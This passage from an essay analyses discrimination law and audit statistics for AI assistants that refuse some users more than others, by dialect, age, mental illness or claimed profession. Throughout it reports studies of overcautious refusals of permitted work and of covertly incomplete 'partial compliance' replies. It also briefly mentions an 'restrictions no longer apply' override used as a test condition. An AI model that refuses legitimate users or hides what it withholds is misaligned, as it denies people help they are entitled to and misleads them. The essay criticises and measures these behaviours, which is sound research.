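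### A public chatbot

If the woman with the sleeping pills could prove that a public chatbot refuses questions about medicines twice as often when they are written in African American English, she would probably still lose in most of the United States. Title II does not seem to cover the chatbot, and she has no evidence of the intent that section 1981 and the Unruh Act require. A user in New Jersey would have a plausible but untested disparate impact claim against the developer.

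In Britain, the developer is providing a service to the public, so the user's case would probably depend on whether the developer could show that its caution toward dialect speakers was proportionate. If it could not, she should win, though she might get only a declaration that the refusals were unlawful and a little money.

### A bank's loan assistant

Suppose a bank licenses a model to answer customers' questions on its website. When customers ask which kinds of income count toward a mortgage, the model answers those who write in standard English but tells many who write in African American English to visit a branch. Nobody has applied for a loan yet, so the bank might say it has made no decision.

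The Fair Housing Act reaches further. Under the housing department's long-standing rules, it is discrimination to refuse someone information about mortgages, or about how to apply for them, because of race. The Act also allows disparate impact claims. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, a 2023 decision that Swisher cites, a federal judge let homeowners use one to challenge an insurer's claims-processing software. They alleged that the software subjected Black policyholders to more scrutiny and delay, which is more like being sent to a branch than being denied a loan. The bank would probably be liable if the customers proved the gap and its cause, and the bank could not justify it.

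If the customers had asked about car loans, their case would be much weaker. The federal credit rule no longer recognizes disparate impact, and its ban on discouraging applicants now focuses on statements suggesting that the lender would treat them worse because of race or another protected trait. "Please visit a branch" does not suggest that. The customers could still argue that the statute itself covers disparate impact, or rely on state law.

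The model's developer is less likely to be held liable in either version. The Fair Housing Act's section on home loans applies to those whose business includes such transactions, and a general AI company's business usually does not. A vendor that sells a specialized tool is more exposed to liability. In *Louis v. SafeRent* (2023), a federal judge in Massachusetts let renters sue a company whose scores helped landlords choose tenants, and the company later settled for more than $2 million.

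### A hospital's triage assistant

In the last case, an assistant on a hospital's website asks patients about their symptoms and tells them whether to come in. It declines to assess many patients who write in African American English and gives them a telephone number instead. The hospital accepts Medicare, so section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids it to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.

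A 2024 regulation applies that ban to tools that support decisions about patients' care. It also requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use variables measuring race or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Swisher notes that the health department declined to address proxy discrimination explicitly. Dialect is not obviously a variable that "measures" race, so a hospital could argue that it had no duty to look for this problem. That argument would be much harder to make after patients had complained.

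The patient might recover little. Section 1557 uses the enforcement rules of older statutes, and many courts require private plaintiffs alleging race discrimination to prove intent, as under Title VI. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), the Supreme Court also ruled out damages for emotional distress under section 1557. Her best chance of a discrimination remedy would be through the health department's civil rights office, but the current administration is unlikely to pursue an unintended racial disparity. If the delay injured her, an ordinary negligence claim would probably be worth more.

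The hospital is therefore responsible for the assistant but faces little risk of paying damages for discrimination. Section 1557 does not cover the developer unless the developer itself receives federal health funding. In the EU, an assistant built for emergency triage would be high-risk under the AI Act. Once those rules apply, the developer would have to examine its data for bias, and the hospital would have to monitor the system in use.

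## When safety can justify unequal refusals

Most courts would accept that preventing overdoses or cyberattacks is a legitimate aim. A developer would find it harder to show that refusing these particular people serves that aim. In the sedative case, it would have to show that refusing prevents harm, that people who write in African American English are at greater risk than others who ask the same question, and that no fairer method works about as well. In Europe, it would also have to show that the harm prevented outweighs the burden on the people refused.

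In Britain, a company that refuses people because they are Black cannot justify doing so with statistics, however accurate, because the Equality Act allows a justification for direct discrimination only for age.

### The refusal decision rule

Suppose that answering a request is worth $B$ to the user, and that it raises the probability of a harm of size $H$ by $p$. An assistant should refuse when

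$$pH > B,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{B}{H}$$

Here $p$ counts only the harm that the answer adds. If the packet gives the maximum dose, someone who wants to exceed it can read it there, so a refusal prevents little harm. A refusal could add harm if the user guesses the dose instead.

Knowing who is asking changes the decision only if it moves $p$ across the threshold $B/H$. In the following invented cases, the benefit $B$ is 1 and the harm $H$ is 100, so the threshold is 1%.

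- An ordinary meal plan harms 0.2% of everyone who asks for one, but 10% of those who say they have anorexia. The expected harm is 0.2 for users in general and 10 for users who disclose the illness, so the disclosure changes the decision.
- Naming a poison that leaves no trace leads to harm 40% of the time when a man asks and 35% when a woman asks. Both figures are so far above 1% that the user's sex makes no difference.
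- Giving the maximum dose of a sleeping pill leads to harm 0.98% of the time when the question is in standard English and 1.02% when it is in African American English. Under the rule, the assistant refuses only the dialect speakers. But each refusal prevents 1.02 units of harm and costs 1 unit of benefit, so the net gain is 0.02 units, and almost 99% of the people refused would have come to no harm.

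A court that applies proportionality could reasonably reject the refusals in the third case even if the probabilities were exact. In practice, no developer can estimate them exactly.

Some evidence supports the first case. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on questions about food, and an eating-disorder clinician on the team judged 268 of the replies. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered every question in that sample. The clinician rated 1 of its 23 answers to ordinary requests unsafe when the user had not mentioned an eating disorder, and 21 of 23 when the user had. The sample is small and the clinician was not independent, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

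### Statistical discrimination

Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone judges an individual by the average of her group. The argument for it is simple. Suppose a share $q_a$ of users have attribute $a$, their probability of harm is $p_a$, and the overall average is $\bar p$. An assistant that ignores the attribute achieves an average net benefit of

$$\max(0,\;B-\bar pH)$$

and one that uses it achieves

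$$\sum_a q_a\max(0,\;B-p_aH)$$

The second figure is never smaller, because an assistant that can decide separately for each group can always make the same decision for all of them.

Using an attribute can also reduce refusals. Suppose users ask how to fast for several days on water alone, a fifth of them are under 18, and the probability of harm is 4% for teenagers and 0.5% for adults. With the same benefit and harm as before, the average probability of harm is 1.2%, so an assistant that ignores age refuses everyone. One that uses age refuses only the teenagers and produces a net benefit of 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 per request. If only a tenth of users were teenagers, the average would fall to 0.85%, and the assistant that ignores age would answer everyone, including the teenagers.

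The main objection is that individuals are refused because of their group's risk, even if their own risk is low. In the example, 96% of the teenagers would have come to no harm. The US Supreme Court took this objection seriously in *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), in which a city department made women pay more into its pension plan because women live longer on average. The Court held that Title VII protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man.

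Defenders of statistical discrimination reply that every rule generalizes. They are right that refusing all questions about fasting also turns away people who would have been fine. But an assistant that is warier of a group wrongly refuses the same people whatever they ask about, while a rule about fasting affects only those who ask about fasting.

The formula also assumes that the developer knows each group's probability of harm. Developers rarely learn what users do with an answer, so their estimates may rest on stereotypes. If a developer believes that the risk for older users is 1.5% when it is really 0.5%, it will refuse all of them and lose half a unit of net benefit with each refusal. Even when the probabilities are correct, error rates can differ between groups.

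### Estimated age

The safety case for unequal refusals is strongest when they depend on age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) cites research on how teenagers differ from adults in risk perception, impulse control and susceptibility to peers. The Equality Act's rules on services do not protect people under 18 from age discrimination, so a complaint in Britain would more likely come from a young adult whom the system mistakes for someone under 18.

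OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may look at the general topics a user discusses, the times of day she is active, how she uses the account and how old it is. Its prediction can override the date of birth she gave. For accounts that seem to belong to teenagers, ChatGPT is stricter about graphic violence, dangerous challenges, sexual or violent role play, and content about extreme dieting. When the company is unsure, it applies the teenage settings.

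The system misclassifies both minors and adults. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version.

Suppose, in the fasting example, that the system mistakes 12% of teenagers for adults and 10% of adults for teenagers. The 10% figure is invented. Using the system's age estimates is still better than refusing everyone, but the net benefit falls from 0.4 to about 0.29 per request, and 31% of the people refused are adults. Applying the teenage settings when a user's age is uncertain raises that share.

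How easily an adult can correct the mistake therefore matters a lot. OpenAI lets misclassified adults prove their age with a live selfie or a government ID through a company called Persona, which deletes the material within seven days. That works for most people, but some adults have no ID, and TechRadar found users who saw the check as an invasion of privacy.

An adult mistaken for a minor loses access to some content at OpenAI but to the whole service at Anthropic, which doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports that Anthropic flags users it suspects of being minors and deactivates their accounts. In some US states, Claude's mobile app also relies on ages supplied by the app store. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* says the company can't correct those ages, so the user has to contact the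 store.

### Claimed professions and verified credentials

A user can claim any profession for free, and malicious users learn which claims work. Suppose that 3% of the people who ask about a dangerous drug are malicious and will cause harm if the assistant answers, that the harm is 40 times the benefit, and that 30% of the honest users are doctors. The threshold is 2.5%, so the assistant should refuse anonymous users. If the honest doctors and a tenth of the malicious users say they are doctors, only about 1% of the people making that claim are malicious, and the assistant should answer them. If every malicious user makes the claim, the share is

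$$\frac{0.03}{0.03+0.97\times 0.30}\approx 9.3\%$$

The claim has become a reason for suspicion. In this example, it stops justifying an answer once about a quarter of malicious users learn to make it.

Some models do treat professional claims this way. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team", and 11.6% of the others. Among requests containing a word such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50.0% of those that mentioned authorization and 28.7% of those that didn't. All of the students were authorized, so these were false refusals.

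Students may have mentioned authorization mainly when a task sounded dangerous, which would explain part of the gap. Removing the authorization claims lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7% on the same tasks. But the researchers seem to have rewritten only the refused requests, and some might have received an answer on a second try anyway.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) tested four small open models on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with and without an opening claim that the user is a defense lawyer or works for a supreme court. Both claims made three of the models refuse more often, while Qwen 3 almost never refused. In two of those three models, claiming a legal job caused more refusals than telling the model that its restrictions no longer applied.

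The effect also depended on language. When the user claimed to work for a supreme court, refusals by the Swiss model Apertus rose from 1.4% to 25.0% in French, but only from 1.9% to 3.1% in German. The claim means the same thing in both languages, so a developer could hardly defend the French result as a sensible response to risk.

Pucci and colleagues report the opposite effect in one model, Qwen, which fully refused 5.9% of the prompts that invoked a doctor's authority and 52.4% of those that did not. The comparison is misleading because the two sets contained different requests. Most of the prompts that did not invoke a doctor asked permission to eat something, as in "Can I eat butter?", and Qwen refused 59% of these. The prompts that did invoke a doctor asked for food suggestions or meal plans. The published totals imply that Qwen refused only about 2% of such requests when the user claimed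 no authority. When similar requests are compared, the other two models' refusal rates also changed by only a few percentage points.

Telling users to explain their job is therefore an unreliable way to reduce false refusals. Verification solves the problem of false claims. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, has three levels at which it relaxes Claude's safeguards for approved security professionals. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers work such as malware analysis. They need a paid plan and a government ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Only organizations can get permission to use Claude for authorized attacks. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven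 days.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower and open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, although OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

Checking a credential is fairer than guessing from how someone writes, but credential requirements can also create disparities. Certificates and subscriptions cost money, and an independent researcher may be as competent as someone at a large institution. By analogy with Duke Power's diploma requirement, a developer should be able to show that each requirement separates safe users from dangerous ones. A program open to all would charge nothing to apply, accept several kinds of evidence, and offer an appeal. Even then, it would mainly suit people who regularly need restricted answers, because hardly anyone will upload a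 passport to ask one question about a sleeping pill.

### Countries under sanctions

When the law requires a developer to block a country, the developer doesn't have to prove that the country's residents are dangerous. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that in June 2026 the US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* reports that the government later lifted the controls and that Anthropic was preparing to restore access.

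A legal requirement excuses only the refusals it requires. A rule that covers only people in Iran doesn't justify refusing a woman in Toronto who mentions that she is Iranian. A developer that refuses her anyway because it thinks Iranians are more likely to misuse an answer is practicing statistical discrimination by national origin, and it would need adequate evidence for that belief.

### Disclosed mental illness

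Disclosing a mental illness can change the risk of some requests but not others. Of the models Pucci and colleagues tested, Gemma 2 9B was the most sensitive to disclosure. It fully refused 5% of ordinary food requests when the user had not mentioned an eating disorder and 94% when the user had. The clinician rated every full refusal in the sample safe, but clinicians also warned that sending an isolated person to a factsheet may not help. They noted that people with eating disorders often hide their symptoms. An assistant that refuses users who disclose an illness gives them another reason to hide it.

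Some differences in that experiment have no such explanation. Llama 3.1 8B fully refused 67% of prompts from users who said they were men, 57% from women and 47% from nonbinary people, although the requests were the same.

The harmless tasks that Yildirim gave to AI agents had little to do with health, so extra caution is harder to justify on them. When a biography disclosing a mental health condition was added, Claude Opus 4.5's average completion score fell from 5.5% to 4.4% on harmful tasks and from 59.5% to 44.6% on harmless ones. That is a loss of 14.9 points of useful work for a reduction of 1.1 points in harmful work. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, the trade would be worthwhile only if a completed harmful task did more than about 13 times as much harm as a completed harmless one did good. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, the ratio would have to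 exceed 1,300. Part of the loss came from ordinary details in the biography, which don't justify it any better than the health disclosure does.

In Britain, a long-term mental illness often counts as a disability, and direct discrimination because of disability has no safety defense. But the Equality Act allows a defense when the unfavorable treatment is because of something arising from the disability, such as the danger that a very low-calorie diet poses to someone with anorexia. That defense could cover an AI's refusal to write a meal plan for that person, but not a refusal to fix their spreadsheet.

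### Dialect

Nobody has shown that people who write in African American English are more likely to misuse an answer than others who send the same request. Users can express distress in that dialect or in standard English, and the assistant should respond to what they say in either case. Without evidence of a difference in risk, the developer cannot say that using dialect makes its refusals more accurate. Even a small proven difference would be worth very little, as in the third case above.

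### Alternatives to refusal

The simplest alternative is to judge the request and ignore who sent it. For dialect, this should not reduce safety. For age, it forces the developer to choose between refusing adults and giving teenagers answers that could harm them. Ignoring the sender is also harder than it sounds, because the request itself is written in the user's dialect.

Asking a clarifying question is often better because it can reveal the fact that matters. Suppose that, in the sedative case, 5% of people who ask about the dose are in danger and that the harm is 40 times the benefit. The expected harm of answering everyone is about twice the expected benefit, so the assistant should refuse. If it first asks what they have taken, and four-fifths of those in danger answer truthfully, it can direct them to help. Only about 1% of the remaining users are in danger, so it can answer them.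 Under these assumptions, asking first makes answering the remaining users worthwhile as long as slightly more than half of the people in danger are honest.

Users and mental health professionals in Tang and colleagues' study similarly recommended working out a user's intent in stages and with her help. The clinicians whom Pucci and colleagues consulted suggested short reflective questions, such as "Are you sure you want to know this?" But malicious users will lie, and Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated agent can't always stop to ask. An assistant that questions only dialect speakers would also replace one disparity with another.

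A partial answer makes sense when most of the danger comes from one part of the information. Suppose a full answer has a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 2, so the assistant should not give it. If the general part alone has a benefit of 0.7 and an expected harm of 0.1, giving that part is much better than refusing.

Users seem to prefer partial answers to flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to imagine having a harmless or malicious reason for a request and rate the reply. Partial compliance reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, whatever the imagined reason. The nine language models they tested rarely replied this way, and reward models often scored it lower than any other kind of refusal, so training may discourage it.

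These ratings are weak evidence that partial compliance is fair. Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and never says that it is refusing. Users may prefer such replies partly because they don't notice what is missing. If an assistant gave them mostly to one group, an audit that counted only refusals would miss the unequal treatment. A fairer reply would give the usual dose and the warning about alcohol, then say that the maximum depends on facts the user hasn't given.

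Partial answers can also be unsafe. Pucci and colleagues found replies that began by recommending a specialist, which made them look careful, but then supplied the dangerous diet.

The last alternative is to retrain the model on matched examples. The developer writes pairs of requests, $x_i$ and $x_i'$, that differ only in a cue such as dialect, and has experts decide whether the assistant should answer. If $r(x)$ is the model's probability of refusing, the developer can add a penalty to the usual training loss $L_0$:

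$$L=L_0+\lambda\sum_i\bigl(r(x_i)-r(x_i')\bigr)^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on treating the two versions alike. The penalty would be zero if the model refused everyone, so training also has to reward it for answering the harmless pairs. The developer should leave out pairs in which the cue changes the danger, such as a diet request with and without a mention of anorexia. Another option is to remove the cue's direction from the model's activations, but this can affect other traits.

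### Searching for an alternative and recording the search

Only the developer can build and test a less discriminatory alternative, so if it wants to defend its refusals, it should search for one before release. It could start with a set of real and invented requests, each in several versions, and ask experts to rate the danger and benefit of answering each one without seeing who sent it. After deciding how much extra risk it could accept, it could compare several versions of the assistant, as in this invented example.

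| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused, standard English | Harmless requests refused, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 4.0% | 2% | 10% |
| Less cautious with everyone | 6.5% | 1% | 5% |
| Asks a question when unsure | 4.1% | 2% | 4% |
| Retrained on matched pairs | 4.0% | 2% | 3% |

Making the model less cautious with everyone halves the refusals, but dialect speakers still face five times as many as other users, and the model answers more harmful requests. The retrained model is as safe as the current one and has a much smaller gap in refusals between the two groups, so the developer could no longer say that safety requires the current refusals. If retraining had failed, the developer would have to explain why a 0.1-point rise in harmful answers was enough reason not to use the clarifying question.

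The developer should repeat the comparison on requests it did not use in the search, to rule out a chance result. Its records should include the versions it rejected and why, the experts' disagreements, and the date of each decision. They should also show how the developer set $B$ and $H$, since a developer could justify almost any refusal by choosing a large enough harm afterwards.

Lawyers may advise a company to run the search under attorney-client privilege, which allowed Workday to withhold its bias tests. But a company that relies on its search as a defense would generally have to disclose it. It could keep legal advice separate from an ordinary engineering record that it is willing to show a court.

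## How to audit refusals for proxy effects

A developer comparing versions of its assistant, or a plaintiff trying to prove a disparity, has to measure how much a cue about the user changes the refusal rate. Four methods can help, and they differ in what they can prove.

| Method | Causation | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | Shows whether changing the cue changes refusals of the chosen requests | Shows little if the requests are invented |
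| Name swaps on real chats | Shows whether changing the name changes replies to real requests | Shows how much names matter in ordinary use, but nothing about dialect |
| Regression on usage logs | Shows an association, which may have other causes | Shows how often each group meets a refusal |
| Internal probes | Show that the model represents a cue; only editing the activations can show that it uses it | Show almost nothing |

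Outsiders can send paired prompts to any assistant they can use. Name swaps on private chats and regressions on logs require the developer's data, and probes require the model's weights. Most audits therefore start with paired prompts.

### Choosing the requests and the cue

The most informative requests are those the assistant sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. Suppose that writing in dialect multiplies the odds of a refusal by 1.65. If the assistant refuses a request 50% of the time in standard English, it will refuse the dialect version 62% of the time. If it refuses a request only 1% of the time in standard English, the rate for the dialect version will be 1.6%, a difference that is very hard to detect.

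The auditor can find boundary requests by sending each candidate in a large pool about ten times and keeping those that the assistant sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. The pool should include every request in both standard English and dialect, because screening only the standard English versions would drop requests that the assistant refuses only in dialect. The test itself needs new replies, since some requests will pass the screen by chance.

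Testing only boundary requests overstates the gap in ordinary use. Suppose boundary requests make up 5% of real requests and have a gap of 8 percentage points, while all other requests have a gap of 0.1 points. The overall gap is then 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.5 points. The auditor should also test a random sample of ordinary requests, or weight the results by how common each kind of request is.

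The two versions of a request should differ in one cue and mean the same thing, which is difficult with dialect. Haq and Saldías drafted their African American English instruction with a language model's help and checked it against linguistic references, but did not involve native speakers. The instruction uses spellings such as "wif" for "with" and reads more like an imitation of the dialect than something a person would type to an assistant.

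Kondapally and colleagues used tweets from earlier researchers who had worked in the opposite direction, selecting real tweets in the dialect and paying people to rewrite them in standard English. The dialect is therefore natural, but those researchers kept only tweets they were 99.9% confident were in the dialect, so milder everyday usage is missing. For the sedative case, an auditor could collect real questions about medicines from speakers of the dialect, then have other speakers check that the standard English versions mean the same.

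Control versions of a prompt help explain a gap in refusal rates. Hofmann and colleagues used text with random errors and text in another regional dialect as controls, and both would also suit a refusal audit. For a stated cue such as race, the control is a biography that differs only in the word for that cue, because adding any biography can raise refusals. If a cue changes the right answer, as a mention of anorexia does for a diet request, the auditor should analyze those pairs separately.

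### Repeating the test and labeling the replies

The auditor should send each version to the assistant several times, each time in a new conversation with memory turned off. The auditor should run these tests in random order, in case the developer updates the assistant partway through.

An audit needs several wordings of each request, because a difference between users can depend on the wording. Eloundou and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which it took to mean either education or engineering. How often it chose each meaning depended on the user's name. When they changed "5" to "some", the difference between names disappeared.

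The next step is to decide which replies are refusals. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of six models that describe people in photographs, counts a reply as a refusal if it explicitly declines, is blank, or gives a disclaimer without ever answering the question. A search for phrases such as "I can't" would miss blank replies.

Small mistakes in a text search for refusals can hide most of a gap. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on requests about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. In one set of requests, about decisions such as whether to give someone housing assistance, Llama 3.1 8B refused 58 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. The original search missed 20 of the refusals about North Koreans because they used a curly apostrophe in "can't" and it recognized only a straight one.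 Without a correction, the ratio would have been 1.15.

Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring the remaining replies, which hides any disparity in who gets refused. Putting the refusals back did not help when Kashif and colleagues scored them with seven tools, including lists of offensive or biased words and language models acting as judges. One word list rated refusals as cleaner than answers, so the group that Llama refused more often looked less badly treated. Another seemed to detect the disparity, but only because it listed "can" as a hateful word and split "can't" into "can" and "t". The Llama judge flagged just 14% of refusals in one set and 9% in the other.

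These tools fail because they score one reply at a time, and a polite refusal looks harmless on its own even when one group is refused more often than another. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate separately from bias in the answers, and counting replies that give a disclaimer and then answer as a third category. Their requests varied the person discussed rather than the user, but the advice applies equally to audits that vary the user.

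A language model that labels replies may also misread dialect. Suppose the assistant refuses 5% of requests in both standard English and dialect, and the labeling model catches 95% of refusals. But it mistakes 1% of answers for refusals when the request is in standard English and 3% when it is in dialect. The audit would then measure refusal rates of 5.7% and 7.6%, even though the true rates are equal.

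The simplest precaution is to give the labeling model the standard English version of the question with every reply. The prompt should leave out the user's group. When Eloundou and colleagues included the group for each reply, GPT-4o labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, even after they swapped the groups. The labeling model should also process one user at a time, because Kondapally and colleagues found that models judge dialect more harshly in side-by-side comparisons.

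People should then check a random sample of labels for each group by hand. Haq and Saldías checked 504 replies this way and found that their keyword search produced no false alarms and caught 98.5% of the failures. Those figures are for all the replies together, and an audit also needs the error rates for each version.

### Estimating the difference

With several replies per version, the auditor first calculates a refusal rate for each request in each version. If $r_i^D$ is the rate for request $i$ in dialect and $r_i^S$ is the rate in standard English, the estimated effect over $n$ requests is

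$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^D-r_i^S\right)$$

The standard error of the mean difference is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ differences. Because the auditor chose which version to send, a mean difference much larger than the standard error must come from the wording, not from what different people ask about.

If each version goes out only once, McNemar's test is suitable. It was used for paired outcomes in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), an audit whose subjects included ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test ignores pairs in which both versions got the same result. If the assistant refused only the dialect version of $b$ requests and only the standard version of $c$, the statistic is

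$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

With $b=24$ and $c=8$, McNemar's statistic, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, is 8. If dialect made no difference, a value at least that large would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time.

A handful of mismatched pairs proves little. Haq and Saldías point to 706 prompts that got acceptable replies in some versions and failed replies in others, and treat this as isolating the effect of stated race. But each version got only one reply, so some of those mismatches would have happened even if stated race had no effect. Their regression across all prompts, which gives each prompt its own baseline refusal rate, is better evidence.

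The number of requests needed depends mostly on the size of the gap. To compare two separate sets of requests with refusal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual approximation for the number in each group is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For rates of 3% and 5%, the calculation is

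$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times(0.0291+0.0475)}{0.0004}\approx 1{,}500$$

An audit with only 200 requests per group would miss this gap about five times in six, so a finding of "no significant difference" from an audit that small is very weak evidence that the gap doesn't exist. Distinguishing refusal rates of 2% and 10% takes only about 135 requests per group.

Testing each request in both dialect and standard English can reduce the number of requests an audit needs. If the assistant refuses 3% of requests only in dialect, 1% only in standard English and 2% in both, its refusal rates are 5% for dialect and 3% for standard English, and about 780 pairs are enough to detect the difference.

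Repeats of one request do not count as independent requests. If the auditor sends $m$ requests $k$ times each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between replies to the same request, the results are worth about as much as this number of independent requests:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Ten replies to each of 150 requests make 1,500 replies. If $\rho$, the correlation between replies to the same request, is 0.8, they provide only about as much information as one reply to each of 183 independent requests. Repeats reduce the noise in each request's refusal rate, but they can't show whether the result holds for other requests.

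### The four-fifths rule

Many employers use a simpler test, the four-fifths rule in the 1978 federal guidelines on hiring. If an employer hires 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.7, and the employer fails because the ratio is below 0.8. Under the guidelines, smaller differences can also count if they are large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance.

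The rule is misleading when refusals are rare. The natural equivalent of being selected is getting an answer. Suppose an assistant refuses 11% of one group's requests and 3.6% of another's, roughly the rates that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found for Claude 3 Opus with less educated foreign users and with no user information. The ratio of answer rates is

$$\frac{1-0.11}{1-0.036}=\frac{0.89}{0.964}\approx 0.92$$

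The assistant passes easily, although it refuses the first group three times as often. If $p_0$ is the lower refusal rate, the assistant fails only when the other group's rate exceeds

$$0.2+0.8\,p_0$$

With $p_0$ at 3.6%, that is about 23%. An assistant that never refused one group could refuse a fifth of the other group's requests and still pass. Swisher's ceiling on mutual information has the same weakness.

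Applying the rule to refusal rates instead creates the opposite problem. Rates of 0.02% and 0.01% would fail, although the difference is one request in 10,000. An audit should report both refusal rates, their difference, their ratio and the margin of error. For rates of 5% and 3% measured on 1,500 independent requests each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points.

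### Many groups and interacting cues

An audit that makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A less obvious mistake is to compare the spread across many groups with the difference between two runs. Suppose the assistant refuses a request 10% of the time, whoever asks. Two runs of the same request will disagree 18% of the time. If the auditor sends the request under six identities, the chance of getting at least one refusal and at least one answer is

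$$1-0.1^6-0.9^6\approx 47\%$$

The second figure is 2.6 times the first, although identity makes no difference. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AgentFairBench* that they made this mistake with scores. In an earlier draft, they found that the spread across six groups was 2.4 times the difference between two runs and called it a substantial disparity, but chance alone produces a ratio of about 2.25.

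Morla and colleagues recommend a randomization test. The auditor shuffles the identity labels among the replies to each request, recalculates the gap between the groups' average refusal rates, and repeats this thousands of times. If identity made no difference, every arrangement of the labels would be equally likely. With $B$ shuffles, of which $G$ produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

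$$\frac{1+G}{1+B}$$

This test showed small differences in how models scored job applicants with different names, and applicants with names typical of white men scored lowest. Four results remained statistically significant after a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms. Other reasonable ways of making the correction would have left six or three. The auditor should therefore choose the comparisons and the correction before seeing the data.

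Cues can also interact. An assistant might treat dialect alone and a claim to be a nurse alone as harmless but become suspicious of the two together. Testing this requires all four combinations. If $p_{DN}$ is the refusal rate with both cues, $p_D$ and $p_N$ are the rates with one, and $p_0$ is the rate with neither, the interaction is

$$(p_{DN}-p_N)-(p_D-p_0)$$

Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many requests as detecting an average effect of the same size. As cues are added, the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test in full. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used 15 personas and nine wordings, which gave 135 combinations for every text. They sampled about ten per text, balanced so that each persona and wording appeared about equally often. This works well for average effects but leaves little data on any one combination.

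### Names on real conversations

Invented requests may not resemble what people ask, so Eloundou and colleagues replayed 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus users had sent from late 2023 to January 2024, changing only the user's first name. They used 30 common names to study gender and 320 names to study race and gender together. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different reply would have changed what the user wrote next.

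The design limited how much of the private chats people saw. Software first removed personal details, then GPT-4o read the chats and produced totals and short descriptions of patterns. The crowd workers who checked GPT-4o's ratings saw only chats from two public datasets.

GPT-4o compared the quality of the replies and looked for harmful stereotypes, such as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Chance produces some of these pairs even if names have no effect, so the researchers subtracted the reverse cases:

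$$H=P(\text{stereotyped pair})-P(\text{reversed pair})$$

The study found no significant difference in quality by gender or race. Net harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 random pairs for every model tested, though the rate exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with people's on gender (correlation 0.86), but less on differences between Black and white names (0.67) and much less on differences between Hispanic and white names (0.34). The results on race are therefore less reliable.

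The researchers removed refusals from this analysis and compared refusal rates separately. They did so because GPT-4o tended to label a pair of responses as a harmful stereotype whenever ChatGPT refused one name and answered the other, even if ChatGPT refused both names equally often overall. With refusals at 1% and stereotypes at 0.1%, the random refusals would have hidden the stereotypes. A refusal audit could use the same replay method and would be simpler, since nobody would have to judge what counts as a stereotype.

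This is strong causal evidence about real requests, but only about names. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect bias caused by writing style or choice of topic, so it would miss the sedative case. Morla and colleagues point out that names that signal race also signal class. The result also depends on how the product supplies the name. Stereotypes were roughly twice as common when the name came from memory as when it came from the user's written profile, which ChatGPT's instructions described as irrelevant to 99% of requests.

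### Usage logs and unknown groups

A developer can also use its logs to see who actually meets refusals. A simple logistic regression is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta\,\text{dialect}+\gamma\,\text{topic}$$

where $p$ is the probability of a refusal and $\beta$ measures the association with dialect among requests on the same topic. Suppose the assistant refuses 10% of questions about medicines and 1% of other questions, whoever asks. If medicines account for 30% of requests in dialect and 10% of requests in standard English, the overall refusal rates are 3.7% and 1.9%. Adding topic to the regression correctly reduces $\beta$ to zero.

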